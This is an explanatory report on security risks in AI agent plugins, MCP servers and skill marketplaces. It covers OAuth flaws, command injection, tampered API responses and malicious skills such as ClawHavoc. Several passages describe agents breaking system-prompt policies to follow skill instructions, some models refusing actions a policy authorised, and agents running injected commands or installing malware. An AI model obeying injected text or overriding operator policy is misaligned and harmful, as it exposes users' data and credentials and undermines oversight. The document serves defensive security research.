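Even a cautious model can't classify some instructions correctly from the text alone. Schmotz and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI on their benchmark of 202 pairs, each combining a task with a skill that contained a harmful or questionable instruction. One skill for making presentations told the agent to back up every edited file to a central server. Depending on whether the user's company owns the server, this is either sensible advice or theft. With no further guidance, agents carried out such ambiguous instructions between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the time.

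The researchers then added a policy to the system prompt that forbade the action. The policy generally reduced the rate, but agents still broke it fairly often. In a separate test on three models, adding a supporting sentence to the skill's short description raised the rate by about 17 percentage points even when the policy forbade the action. When the policy instead authorised the action, some models became less willing to perform it, which would make an honest backup skill useless. A more capable model might follow either policy more faithfully, but without a policy it still couldn't tell from the skill file who owns the server.

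## Plugins that wrap an external API

MCP has become the usual way to connect a model to an outside service, such as a calendar or a weather feed. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. A plugin of this kind may hold credentials for the user's accounts and act on arguments that a model wrote, so reading its tool descriptions isn't enough to judge it.

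### One request, from the user to the service and back

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. The assistant reaches the user's online calendar through a remote MCP server, and different companies run the server and the calendar.

The user has to log in first. MCP relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. The user approves the access on a web page, and a program called an authorization server issues an access token. Anyone who has the token can use it. Its scope is the list of actions it permits.

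A well-built calendar plugin uses two tokens. The host holds a plugin token for calling the MCP server, and the MCP server holds a calendar token for calling the calendar service.

| Step | Token in use | Who can check the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the host to move the meeting | None | There are no arguments yet |
| The model writes a tool call with a meeting and a new date | None; the model needs neither token | The host, through its permission rules, and the user, if the host asks for approval |
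| The host sends the call to the MCP server | The plugin token | The MCP server, if its developer wrote such a check |
| The MCP server sends a request to the calendar service | The calendar token | The calendar service, which can reject an impossible date or an action outside the token's scope |
| The calendar service replies, and the MCP server passes on the result | None | The MCP server can check the reply's format |
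| The host adds the result to the context, and the model answers the user | None | Usually nobody checks whether the result is true |

Only the user is well placed to compare the call with the original request. If the calendar token permits changes to events, the calendar service will accept a call to delete every meeting this year just as it would accept one to move a meeting to Friday.

Many plugins handle credentials more simply. A local MCP server normally takes its credentials from its environment on the user's machine. Some remote servers use a single API key (a fixed password for programs) for everyone who calls them.

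### The confused deputy

In the shadowing experiment, the agent, which had the user's permission to send email, was the confused deputy. An API plugin can also be a confused deputy, because it often holds stronger credentials than the people or texts that direct it.

A company might give its document-search plugin an administrator's key to the company's files. If an intern then asks the assistant about salaries, the plugin requests the salary file with that key. The file store returns the file because the key is valid and nothing in the request shows that it came from an intern. The plugin should check the intern's own rights or use a token that carries only those rights. A malicious web page could exploit the same gap by instructing an employee's agent to fetch the file.

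A similar problem can arise during login. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* both describe it in MCP proxies, servers that connect many hosts to one outside service. The proxy always identifies itself to that service with the same ID. Once a user has approved the proxy, the service may store a cookie in the user's browser so it doesn't have to ask for approval again.

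An attacker can then register their own application with the proxy and persuade the user to follow a link. The service recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page, although the user consented only for a different application. The proxy then sends a login code to the attacker's application, and the attacker can use the code to access the outside service as the user. The proxy should prevent this by asking the user about each new application before forwarding the login, as the protocol requires.

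### Weak login

ChatGPT's original plugins had serious login flaws. Salt Security (2024), which sells API security products, described three types in March of that year. According to SecurityWeek, Salt's researchers had found them in the summer of 2023, and the affected companies released patches over the following months.

One flaw was in ChatGPT itself. During installation, a plugin's website gave the user a code, and ChatGPT installed the plugin once it received that code. ChatGPT evidently did not check that the code came from an installation the user had started, so an attacker could send a victim a code for a malicious plugin. ChatGPT would then install the plugin with the attacker's credentials and might forward the victim's messages to it.

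Another flaw was that PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, did not properly verify who was logging in. An attacker who supplied another user's ID could get a code that represented that user. AskTheCode, a plugin built with PluginLab, connected ChatGPT to GitHub, so the attacker could have reached the victim's private repositories without the victim clicking on anything.

Several plugins also failed to check the web address that would receive the login code. The researchers demonstrated this on Charts, a plugin from Kesem AI. A victim who followed a crafted link would have sent the code to the attacker.

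Salt Security found no evidence that anyone had exploited these flaws. By the time it published them, OpenAI had introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that could connect to outside services through "actions". Salt Security thought GPTs posed similar risks. ChatGPT's current apps use MCP.

Login flaws persisted after the change of format. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine types in MCP servers that use OAuth. Some concern how applications register with a server, and others arise when the server passes a login on to another service. Others exist because many hosts run on users' own machines, where they can't keep a permanent secret. The rest are ordinary OAuth mistakes. The researchers found that some servers did not show users the address that would receive the login code, one of the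 few signs that could alert them to an attack like the one on Charts.

### Tokens with too much scope, and tokens passed on unchecked

A token's scope limits what a thief can do with the token. The protocol's security guidance describes a server that lists every permission it supports and a host that requests them all. If the resulting token leaks, for instance through a log file, the thief can use unrelated tools and data. Revoking the token also interrupts everything else the user does with the plugin. The guidance recommends starting with low-risk permissions and asking for more when a task needs them. A calendar plugin could start with permission to read events and ask for permission to change them the first time the user wants to move a meeting.

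The protocol's rules make this harder. When a server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the host should ask for all those on the server's published list. The stated reason is that a general-purpose host rarely knows enough about a service to choose among its permissions, so the user and the authorization server can decide on the consent page. In practice, the plugin's developer has most of the control over how much a user grants, and a developer who asks for everything at once avoids interrupting users later.

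Token passthrough is a different mistake, in which the MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was meant for that server, then forwards it to the outside service. In the calendar example, the host would send a calendar token to the MCP server, which would pass it along. The developer avoids managing a separate login, and the meeting still moves to Friday. But a thief with a calendar token from somewhere else could also use it through the plugin. The calendar's logs might show the wrong program as the source of the request, which makes an incident harder to investigate, and the calendar service might treat the token as if the plugin had already checked it.

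### What the current specification requires

The current MCP specification dates from July 28, 2026. Its section on login and tokens, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. Servers reached over the web "should" follow the section, which in technical standards is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement. Local servers that talk to the host directly should not follow it and should take credentials from their environment. The requirements below therefore apply only where developers have chosen to support authorization.

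| Subject | Required | Left to implementers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended recipient of a token | The host names the server for which it wants the token; the server rejects tokens meant for any other | Whether the authorization server supports this way of binding tokens |
| Calls to outside services | The server uses a separate token and never forwards the host's | How much access the separate token gives |
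| Theft of a login code | The host proves that it started the login; the authorization server accepts only return addresses registered in advance | Whether to return users automatically to an address it does not trust, or to warn them first |
| Scope | The host treats the permissions that the server requests as authoritative | Which permissions exist and how broad they are |
| Storage and lifetime | Hosts and servers store tokens securely | How long a token lasts, though the specification recommends a short life |

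Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) bans passthrough and requires separate tokens. Neither document specifies how to build the authorization server, although much of the system's security depends on it.

The July revision tightened several of these rules. A host may use many authorization servers, and a malicious one could try to obtain a login code that an honest one had issued. The host must now check the issuer's identity whenever the login response includes it. The Agentic AI Foundation expects such checks to reduce the chance that a host accepts a credential in the wrong context. However, authorization servers do not yet have to include their identity, and the check gives no protection when an honest one omits it.

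The revision also began to phase out dynamic registration, the feature that lets an attacker's application sign up with a proxy by itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the replacement has each application identify itself with a document at a web address it controls. Older systems can keep using dynamic registration for now, since the project gives at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature. Under the new method, a malicious program could still pose as a familiar application, because the document shows only who controls the web address, not which program on the user's computer is waiting for the login code.

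### Servers that anyone can call

The specification makes authorization optional, so a server can comply fully and still let strangers use its tools. Waxell's company blog post *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) makes this point and cites Zhou and colleagues' main finding that 40.55% of 7,973 live remote servers exposed tools without authentication.

That study measured login, while *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested how servers behaved when called. Padilla, an independent security researcher, collected addresses from 11 sources, including software registries, MCP directories and internet scans. In four rounds between July 15 and July 24, 2026, Padilla sent the protocol's opening message to up to 4,110 candidates per round. Across all rounds, 640 different servers replied correctly, and 414 of them went through the full set of tests. A scan in May had found about 21,000 MCP endpoints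 on the public internet, so the confirmed servers were a small part of the total.

Padilla's software ran 34 test modules, leaving out those that could overload a server. It found these problems among the 414 servers, and a server could have more than one:

| Problem | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Weak or missing login, including any server without OAuth | 380 |
| Acceptance of malformed protocol messages | 52 |
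| Tool poisoning | 47 |
| Arguments that can run as system or database commands | 38 |
| Input that gets around the declared format | 31 |
| Requests that an outsider can redirect to private addresses | 29 |
| Altered resource addresses that reach data outside the permitted area | 24 |
| Prompt injection through tool results | 22 |
| Exposed tokens or keys | 18 |
| Signs of risky software dependencies | 14 |

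These counts are estimates, because Padilla has not yet measured how often the modules raise false alarms. The 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla confirmed by hand are more certain. Padilla registered them as GitHub security advisories, and when the paper appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo. Padilla did the checking alone and acknowledges that this leaves room for confirmation bias.

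Three of the public cases involved servers that did not check their arguments. A document-search server called lectorium-corpus-mcp inserted the user's search terms directly into a database command, so a crafted search could change the command. Another server, epwforge, fetched any web address it received, including an internal address that can supply credentials for the cloud account. Padilla inferred this from a response time of 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and did not retrieve any credentials. The third, frootai, inserted a tool's input into its own system prompt, so a caller could rewrite the instructions to its model. The developers have since fixed all three.

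In the paper's tests, 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth. Some of these used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so not all of them were open to everyone, although some of the tokens were predictable or even empty. In the July 21 round, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (about 23%) let callers use their tools without any credential.

Even the 91.8% figure probably overstates how rare OAuth is among MCP servers generally. A server that requires a token from the start would reject the opening message and never be tested, so Padilla's sample consists mostly of servers that accept that message without a token. Padilla acknowledges being unable to estimate how much the excluded servers may differ.

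The confirmed servers offered 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring a credential. Anyone who could reach such a tool might be able to take control of the machine behind it. The figure counts tools, and one server can offer many. In the July 21 round, Padilla gave 41 servers the critical rating, which the paper associates with open shell access. Padilla identified the tools mainly from their names, descriptions and input formats, and sent only harmless test commands. Some of these servers may be disposable test environments with little worth stealing.

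Of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were offline three days later. Padilla attributes most of this to experiments and temporary deployments. A smaller share of the critical servers went offline (9 of 41). A server going offline doesn't show that anyone fixed it.

Padilla blames MCP's defaults more than careless developers. The protocol was designed mainly for local programs, which the operating system shields from outside callers. Web access came later, and a standard setup command still creates a web server without a login. Hosting platforms make it easy to put that server on the public internet. Padilla recommends that the development kits turn on OAuth by default, so that developers have to choose deliberately to run an open server.

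### Published MCP vulnerabilities

Public vulnerability records give a rather different picture. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE database, the standard public register of software flaws, for disclosures between January 2025 and February 2026. He and Patel work at Visa, and Wang works at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Their search returned 119 records, many irrelevant because "MCP" has other meanings, such as a kind of chip packaging. After they removed duplicates, unrelated entries and incomplete or unconfirmed reports, 24 validated vulnerabilities remained.

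Fourteen of the vulnerabilities were critical and seven were high severity. Eleven were in MCP servers, eight in hosts and other client software, and five in the development kits that other programs build on. The most common types were command injection (7), path traversal (5), and remote code execution (4). In path traversal, a crafted file path reaches files outside the permitted folder.

The researchers traced 18 of the 24 to poor input checking. Anthropic's own server for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, appears three times. It passed some arguments to Git without cleaning them and did not properly confine requests to the permitted folder. In December 2025, Anthropic fixed the two flaws that the paper examines in detail.

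Four vulnerabilities involved weak access control. Arcade MCP, a development kit, had a hardcoded shared secret. Dive, a desktop host, let a crafted link add a new MCP server without sufficient user confirmation. Even a well-protected server is of limited use if an outsider can change which servers the host connects to.

Login problems are the most common kind in Padilla's audit, while input problems are the most common in the CVE records. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two sources collect problems. A server left open without a login doesn't break the protocol's rules, so there may be no flaw to register, whereas an argument that runs as a command is clearly a bug. Vulnerability records therefore probably understate the number of open servers.

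He et al. attribute the recurring flaws partly to the specification, which they say leaves authentication "largely unspecified". That is hard to reconcile with the detailed authentication rules in the July 2026 version. A more accurate criticism would be that developers can ignore those rules. The researchers also caution against drawing conclusions about MCP as a whole from 24 cases. In addition, 20 of the records give only the year of disclosure, so they can't be used to tell whether the problem is growing.

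### Altered responses that the model accepts as fact

A plugin can return false information even if its login is secure and it checks every argument. Its operator might alter the data, or an intruder might take over the external service. A valid token doesn't rule out either problem, because it only shows that the caller has permission to make the request.

Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, tested how altered API responses affect GPT-3.5 and an early version of Google's Gemini. They removed, added or replaced details in responses from weather, Wikipedia and news services before the model read them, and measured how often this changed the model's answer as intended.

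| Details replaced | GPT-3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Location and temperature in weather data | 93% | 90% |
| Dates in Wikipedia text | 74% | 64% |
| People, organisations and places in news articles | 84% | 70% |

Adding false details to news articles while leaving the true ones in place worked much less often, at 12% for GPT-3.5 and 8% for Gemini. Some absurd changes also failed. When an altered text said midlife crises occur between the ages of 1 and 60, the model still answered 40 to 60. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to reject a false response when it already has the right answer or can infer that something is wrong.

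Both models are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. A newer model may well catch more false dates in an encyclopedia article, but better general knowledge is less useful for checking the information people most need from a plugin, such as today's temperature or the contents of their own calendar. If the calendar plugin falsely reports that it moved Thursday's meeting to Friday, the model has no reason to doubt the report unless it can check the calendar another way.

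## Plugins that run code on the user's machine or server

A false reply from a weather service can mislead the model. If a plugin puts text from that reply into a command, an attacker may also be able to use the text to take control of the computer, even though the plugin's author meant no harm. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw that the author introduced by accident, unlike malware, whose author intends the damage. How serious a vulnerability is depends partly on its reachability, meaning whether hostile text can get to the flawed line of code.

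### How a city name becomes a command

Suppose a travel skill tells the agent to run a script with the name of a destination city. The script inserts the name into a command, such as "search-flights --to Lisbon", and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Certain punctuation makes the shell run a second command inside the first. An attacker could send the user a travel-approval email with such a command where the city should be. If the agent copies that field into the script's argument, the shell runs the attacker's command with the user's permissions.

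Security researchers describe such flaws with these terms:

| Term | Meaning | In the travel skill |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A point where outside data enters the program | The city that the agent supplies |
| Sink | An operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input | The call that gives the line to the shell |
| Sanitizer | A check that makes the data safe before it reaches the sink | A rule that accepts only names on a list of cities |

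The skill is vulnerable if data can get from the source to the sink without passing through an effective sanitizer. The author could also remove the sink by starting the flight-search program directly and passing the city as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets the city.

An agent adds a step between the attacker and the source by building a command from the attacker's content, the user's request and SKILL.md. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) count a skill as exploited if some attacker content leads the agent to build a command that executes the attacker's code when run. That code can run at the skill's own sink or earlier, in the shell that the agent uses to start the skill. In the latter case, the skill doesn't need to have a flaw.

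The researchers found a real business-travel skill, in four near-identical copies, that passed unchecked arguments to the shell in nine places. It also stored login tokens and passengers' identity numbers on disk. However, the commands in its SKILL.md called other scripts directly, so an agent that followed them would not run the nine flawed lines.

Another skill sent excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asked for a Python function to find the chapters, and ran whatever code the model returned. A hidden instruction in the book could make the model add harmful code to the function. The skill, still doing only what its author intended, would then run that code with its own ambient authority, which included access to the user's SSH credentials.

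### Screening every skill on ClawHub

Li and colleagues studied ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills and the largest of its kind. In March 2026 they collected all 48,682 skills, which came from 17,130 authors. Of the skills, 21,580 contained code and the rest contained only written instructions.

They first screened the skills with an automated tool, which compared each skill's dependencies (packages of other people's code) with a public database of vulnerabilities. It also traced data through Python and JavaScript code from agent-supplied inputs to dangerous operations (sinks), and searched for risky installation commands and code that printed passwords or keys. The researchers designed the screen to flag too much rather than miss problems, then reviewed all 3,428 cases from the four main detectors by hand, which took about two person-months.

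A second researcher independently labelled all 848 skills flagged for flaws in their own code. Agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most disputes were about whether the agent or the person running the system sets a particular environment variable. The team also tried a language model as the reviewer. When the model read the whole function around each suspected flaw, about a third of the flaws it reported were false, and it missed more than a third of the real ones.

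### Old flaws in other people's code

The researchers could work out exact dependency versions for 3,128 skills. Of these, 1,555 (49.6%) used a version with a known vulnerability. They make up only 3.2% of ClawHub, because most skills declare no dependencies.

In npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, people usually discover a dependency's flaws after other projects have adopted it. On ClawHub, however, 78.3% of the skills with vulnerable dependencies had at least one flaw that was already public when the author published the skill (57.1% when counting only versions the author had specified). These flaws had been public for a median of 676 days by then, and a fixed version was available in 98.6% of cases.

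Much of this came from careless copying. Five authors published lists of every Python package on a machine, whether or not their skills needed them. Those lists account for 85.8% of the vulnerable Python package versions that authors specified exactly. One author copied a single list into 40 skills.

Agent input could reach a known flaw in only 47 skills, or 3.0% of those affected. For that to happen, a skill has to load the flawed package when it runs, call the function that contains the flaw, and pass that function text an attacker can influence. The skill loaded the package at run time in only 24% of the 21,012 pairings of a skill with a known flaw. The other pairings involved development tools, test files and packages that the skill never used.

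Even the 47 were mostly minor. Fifteen could leak a password, but only if the user kept it in a particular file, and several others could only crash or get stuck in a loop. Only five involved a flaw of much use against an agent, such as remote code execution or path traversal. A marketplace that warned users about every outdated dependency would therefore hide a few real dangers among many harmless alerts.

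### Flaws in the skill's own code

The manual review confirmed exploitable flaws in the skill authors' own code in 315 of the 848 flagged skills. Those 315 are about 1.5% of the skills that contain code. Most of the flaws were command injection, as in the travel example. The true number is higher because the screen had skipped some JavaScript files. Checking those added 32 skills, and a partial check of shell scripts added eight more.

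In 81 of the flagged skills, the author's instructions in SKILL.md were to pass the user's text or outside content to the flagged script. An agent could therefore expose a flaw in that script to attackers simply by following the instructions.

The researchers tried to reproduce 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, using fake credentials and harmless test code. Of the 22 cases in skills' own code, 21 worked from start to finish. In the other, a suspected database flaw, the skill checked its input and rejected the test. None of the 14 dependency cases worked.

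The 21 of 22 result shows that these flaws are usually exploitable once hostile text reaches the skill. The test setup delivered that text, so the result doesn't measure how often an agent would pass it on. It also isn't a success rate for ClawHub as a whole, because the researchers chose many of the cases to cover different kinds of flaw.

### What a live agent did

The researchers answered that with a random sample of 200 other skills flagged for flaws in their own code. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a tool that ran commands through a shell. They planted a harmless test command in a field of the outside content, such as the destination in a travel request. In some trials, they added an instruction to copy the field unchanged.

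The planted command ran with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In 95 of these cases, the agent had copied the command unquoted into its own command line, so the agent's shell executed it before the skill started. Of the 97 skills, 56 had no confirmed flaw.

The team then repeated the 97 successful attacks with two different tools. With the original shell tool, 92 worked again. The other tool started the program without a shell. It took an argument vector, a list that keeps the program's name and each argument separate. With this tool, the travel skill would receive the attacker's command as a city name. The command could run only if the skill itself passed it to a sink, which happened in 10 cases, or 5.0% of the original 200.

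| Outcome with the live agent | Skills with a confirmed flaw | Skills without one |
|---|---|---|
| The command ran at the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| The command ran, but not at the skill's own flaw | 31 | 56 |
| The text reached the sink, but a missing dependency stopped the command | 13 | 5 |
| A check in the skill blocked it | 3 | 15 |
| The agent did not reach the sink | 13 | 54 |

The 5.0% figure understates the danger of the skills' own flaws, because 130 of the 200 skills had no confirmed flaw. Among the 70 that did, the attack succeeded at the skill's own sink in one of every seven. Some of the 13 confirmed cases with a missing dependency might also have succeeded on a complete installation.

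The 48.5% figure comes from one weak model and from skills that a scanner had already flagged, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against current agents. In a small pilot, gpt-4o-mini often tidied up city names, which removed the planted command, but it passed on web addresses and dates unchanged. The larger GPT-4o, tested on five skills, refused text that was recognisably code but still passed on values that looked ordinary. Newer models may refuse more often or quote their arguments more carefully. The weakness in the shell tool doesn't depend on the model, though, and a host that relies on the model to catch hostile arguments has no other check when the model misses one.

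Li and colleagues therefore advise hosts to run the commands documented in skills with an argument vector instead of a shell. In their repeat test, this stopped most of the attacks without changing any skill. It is also practical, because a host's developers can make the change once, while repairing the skills would take hundreds of authors. But the test tool also refused direct attempts to start a shell. A coding agent usually needs a shell for other work, and hostile text could still end up in a command run for that work.

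The remaining flaws are in the skills, so skill authors need to check each argument as it enters the script. Hosts can limit the damage by giving skills less access. The researchers checked 264 skills with confirmed flaws in their own code for access to secrets and the network. In 46% of them, the same code read a secret and used the network, so a single injected command could send the secret out.

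### Installation instructions and printed secrets

A skill can include an installation script, which hosts such as Claude Code don't run automatically. Its SKILL.md can also contain installation commands, which the model may run. A common and risky type of command downloads a script from the internet and runs it before anyone can look at it.

Simple pattern matching found possible risks in 3,440 SKILL.md files. Most were false alarms, many of them security warnings that told users *not* to expose a secret. After checking samples by hand, Li and colleagues estimated that about 910 skills had a genuinely risky instruction in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that had one in an installation script. A scanner that reads only installation scripts would miss nearly all of the risky skills. The researchers counted instructions that the model might read, but did not test how often an agent follows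 them.

Skills can also expose secrets by printing them into the model's context, where any later prompt injection in the same conversation can reach them. The manual review confirmed 22 such leaks, and a sample suggested about 125 more. Li and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found 352 leaks among 17,022 skills in another registry by running the skills, which also catches secrets that appear only at run time.

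### Six months later

Li and colleagues rechecked the skills with vulnerable dependencies six months later, when 1,279 of them were still on ClawHub. In 88.7% of the 16,153 pairings of a skill with a known flaw that they could check, the flaw was still present in the skill's current dependency files. Skill developers had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of pairings.

Most of these authors had not abandoned their skills but were publishing updates without fixing the vulnerable packages. By then, 55% of the skills with vulnerable dependencies had a new version, compared with 43% of all skills. The low repair rate is less dangerous than it looks, because agent input could reach so few of the dependency flaws. But it suggests that more serious flaws may also go unfixed, and the researchers did not measure how often those were repaired.

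381 skills had at least one confirmed problem: a reachable dependency flaw, an exploitable flaw in their own code, or a leaked secret. After six months, 83% of them were still on ClawHub. Together they had more than 529,000 downloads, although automated copying inflates such counts. Their median download count was slightly higher than that of ClawHub as a whole, so the problems were not limited to rarely used skills.

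### Open WebUI and the permission to run code

Some hosts load extensions into a server that many people share, so a flaw can expose everyone's data. Open WebUI is a web interface that organisations run on their own servers to give people access to language models. Its extensions, called Tools and Functions, run Python code with the same access as the server itself, according to Open WebUI's *Security Policy*. Only administrators can create Functions. Creating Tools requires a permission that ordinary users lack by default, and Open WebUI considers granting it equivalent to giving someone a shell on the server.

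The Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-reporting programme run by the security company Trend, reported the code that loads Tools as a vulnerability in October 2025. It objected that the server ran Python from a logged-in user without validating it. Open WebUI's *CVE-2026-0766* (2026) argues that there is nothing to validate, because the user has permission to write a program and asks the server to run it. The Zero Day Initiative published the CVE record in January 2026 with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, then withdrew it in September after accepting that the feature was intentional. Open WebUI admitted that it had been wrong to close the original report without a written explanation.

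The dispute shows why a path from a source to a sink isn't always a vulnerability. A Tool is meant to run the user's code, so the important check is on who may supply that code.

GCVE's *GHSA-P4FX-23FQ-JFG6* (2026) records that Open WebUI checked for the special permission when a user created a Tool, but not when a user edited one. If someone with the permission let a colleague edit a shared Tool, perhaps just to improve its description, the colleague could replace the Tool's code. The server would run the new code even if an administrator had denied the colleague permission to run code. In the standard container setup, the code ran with full administrative rights inside the container and could read other users' chats and the server's API keys. Open WebUI disclosed the flaw in May 2026 and fixed it in version 0.9.5.

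Even with the permission check, a trusted user can install a flawed extension. Open WebUI's *Community Plugins* offers hundreds of Tools and Functions for one-click import and warns that the listings, including featured ones, are unaudited.

### Flawed extensions in ComfyUI

ComfyUI is a program for generating images with AI, in which users connect processing steps called nodes. At startup, the server imports and runs every extension in its custom-nodes folder. *Don't Get Too Comfortable* (Onitza-Klugman, McNamara and Ward, 2024) describes vulnerabilities in several popular extensions. All three researchers work at Snyk, which sells security tools.

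ComfyUI-Manager, the extension that installs other extensions, checked that a requested extension was on an approved list but did not check the extra packages named in the same request. An attacker could request an approved extension together with a malicious package. The developers fixed this by checking the packages against the list too.

Another extension, Impact-Pack, accepted image uploads without checking the file names. An attacker could use a crafted name to place a Python file in the custom-nodes folder, and the server would run it at the next restart. The extension no longer needed the upload feature, so its author removed it. A third extension, Bmad-Nodes, deleted dangerous words from user input before running it as code, but the researchers got around the filter. Its maintainers never replied, so the ComfyUI-Manager team marked the extension as unsafe.

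ComfyUI (2025) responded with a plan to issue warnings about extensions that run text as code, then block them from its registry within about three months. It also planned to stop extensions from installing packages while running. A year later, Tencent's *Arbitrary File Upload Leading to RCE in ComfyUI-Manager* (2026) reported another serious flaw, this one in the extension manager itself. ComfyUI's access controls did not properly protect the manager's data and settings, so an outsider could run code on the server without logging in. The developers have since patched the flaw.

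Attackers don't always need a mistake in a plugin's code. In spring 2026, Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) described a campaign that took over ComfyUI servers to mine cryptocurrency. Censys, which sells internet-scanning services, found more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers open to the internet. The attackers looked for servers without a login that had nodes designed to run Python code, so anyone could send those nodes code to run. If a server had no such node, they tried to install one through ComfyUI-Manager, in some cases directly from GitHub, where the registry's rules don't apply. The attackers' logs recorded 97 successful attacks in one pass over about 6,400 addresses.

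## Malicious, flawed and overpowered plugins

The ComfyUI nodes that attackers used to mine cryptocurrency were dangerous even though they had no bug to fix and there is no sign that anyone wrote them to cause harm. Statistics about plugin stores often count such plugins together with malware and well-intentioned but buggy code, which makes the totals hard to interpret.

### Intent, flaw and exposure

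Intent is whether the author meant the plugin to do harm. A flaw is a mistake that an outsider can exploit. Exposure is how much harm the plugin's capabilities would allow, whatever its author intended.

| Property | Question | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | Did the author mean the plugin to do harm? | A fake wallet tracker that leads users to install a password stealer | Remove the plugin and ban its publisher |
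| Flaw | Can an outsider exploit a mistake in it? | A travel skill that passes a city name to the shell unchecked | Repair the code |
| Exposure | How much harm could the plugin do if something went wrong? | A node that runs any Python code it receives | Limit what the plugin can reach, or accept the risk |

A plugin can have any of these properties without the others. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, point out that a skill with harmless content is still a risk if it grants excessive authority, while a powerful skill may be legitimate and valuable. The properties also interact, since a flaw could do far more harm in a skill that holds a company's cloud password than in one that can only tidy up text.

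Malicious, flawed and overpowered plugins also require different evidence to identify. A reviewer can estimate exposure from the plugin's files without knowing about the author. To show that a flaw matters, the reviewer also has to show that hostile text can reach it. Intent is the hardest to establish because the reviewer has to infer it, usually from what the author tried to hide.

### ClawHavoc, a clear case of malice

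In early 2026 the security firm Koi, which sells tools for controlling what employees install, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of these apparently came from a single campaign.

The skills were disguised as tools people were likely to search for, including cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and stock-market tools. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's. Their documentation looked professional but listed another program as a prerequisite. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a web page. The command installed Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

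The evidence of intent is strong. A YouTube summariser had no need for the extra program, its authors disguised where the program came from, and they used the same method in hundreds of skills. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, traced 314 skills to one ClawHub account and judged all of them malicious (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). It found that no engine flagged one of these skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool. The skill contained almost no code, and the harm came from following its instructions.

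The attack could trick the agent as well as the user. Trend Micro, another security vendor, examined 39 skills that largely overlapped with Koi's set. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. One running GPT-4o either installed the fake program silently or kept asking the user to install it. The malware then displayed a fake dialog box asking for the user's password.

The other six malicious skills Koi found used different methods. Two were working search tools for the betting site Polymarket, with a backdoor hidden in the search code. Another, a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file, which can hold access keys, to an outside address. According to *ASTELD* (2026), ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill.

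Accounts of the campaign's size differ. On February 16, Koi raised its count to 824 malicious skills, but their share of ClawHub fell from 12% to about 8% because the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng et al., 2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 skills, or about 20% of the registry. *SkillGate* (2026) gives 1,184, also about 20%. Those percentages imply a registry of roughly 4,000 or 5,900 skills, both well below Koi's later total. The sources may have combined counts from different dates. They all count malicious skills, not infected computers.

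ClawHub introduced automated screening after the February reports. In May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two new skills that used the same kind of fake prerequisite but a new server. Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own.

### High exposure without malice

After ClawHavoc, marketplaces had good reason to look for hostile authors. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much authority a skill involves as well as whether it looks hostile. The study covered 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers, with 3,947 listings on the skillsmp marketplace and 2,362 on ClawHub. It excluded the most popular listings, which already attract scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone uses.

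A language model read every file in each listing and looked for signs of malicious intent and sources of exposure. It also inferred each skill's capabilities, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. The researchers then had an agent run all but three of the skills in a sandbox, whether or not the first model had found anything suspicious. For most listings, a model from a different company assessed the record of the run.

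Each listing received a threat verdict, based on a score for malicious intent, and a separate exposure level, based on how far the skill's capabilities reached. Of the 6,309 listings, 338 (5.4%) received a verdict other than benign.

| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

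Every listing with a suspicious or malicious verdict had at least medium exposure. But 1,306 of the 1,621 listings at the top two exposure levels (81%) had a benign verdict, so a marketplace that removed every suspicious or malicious listing would leave them in place.

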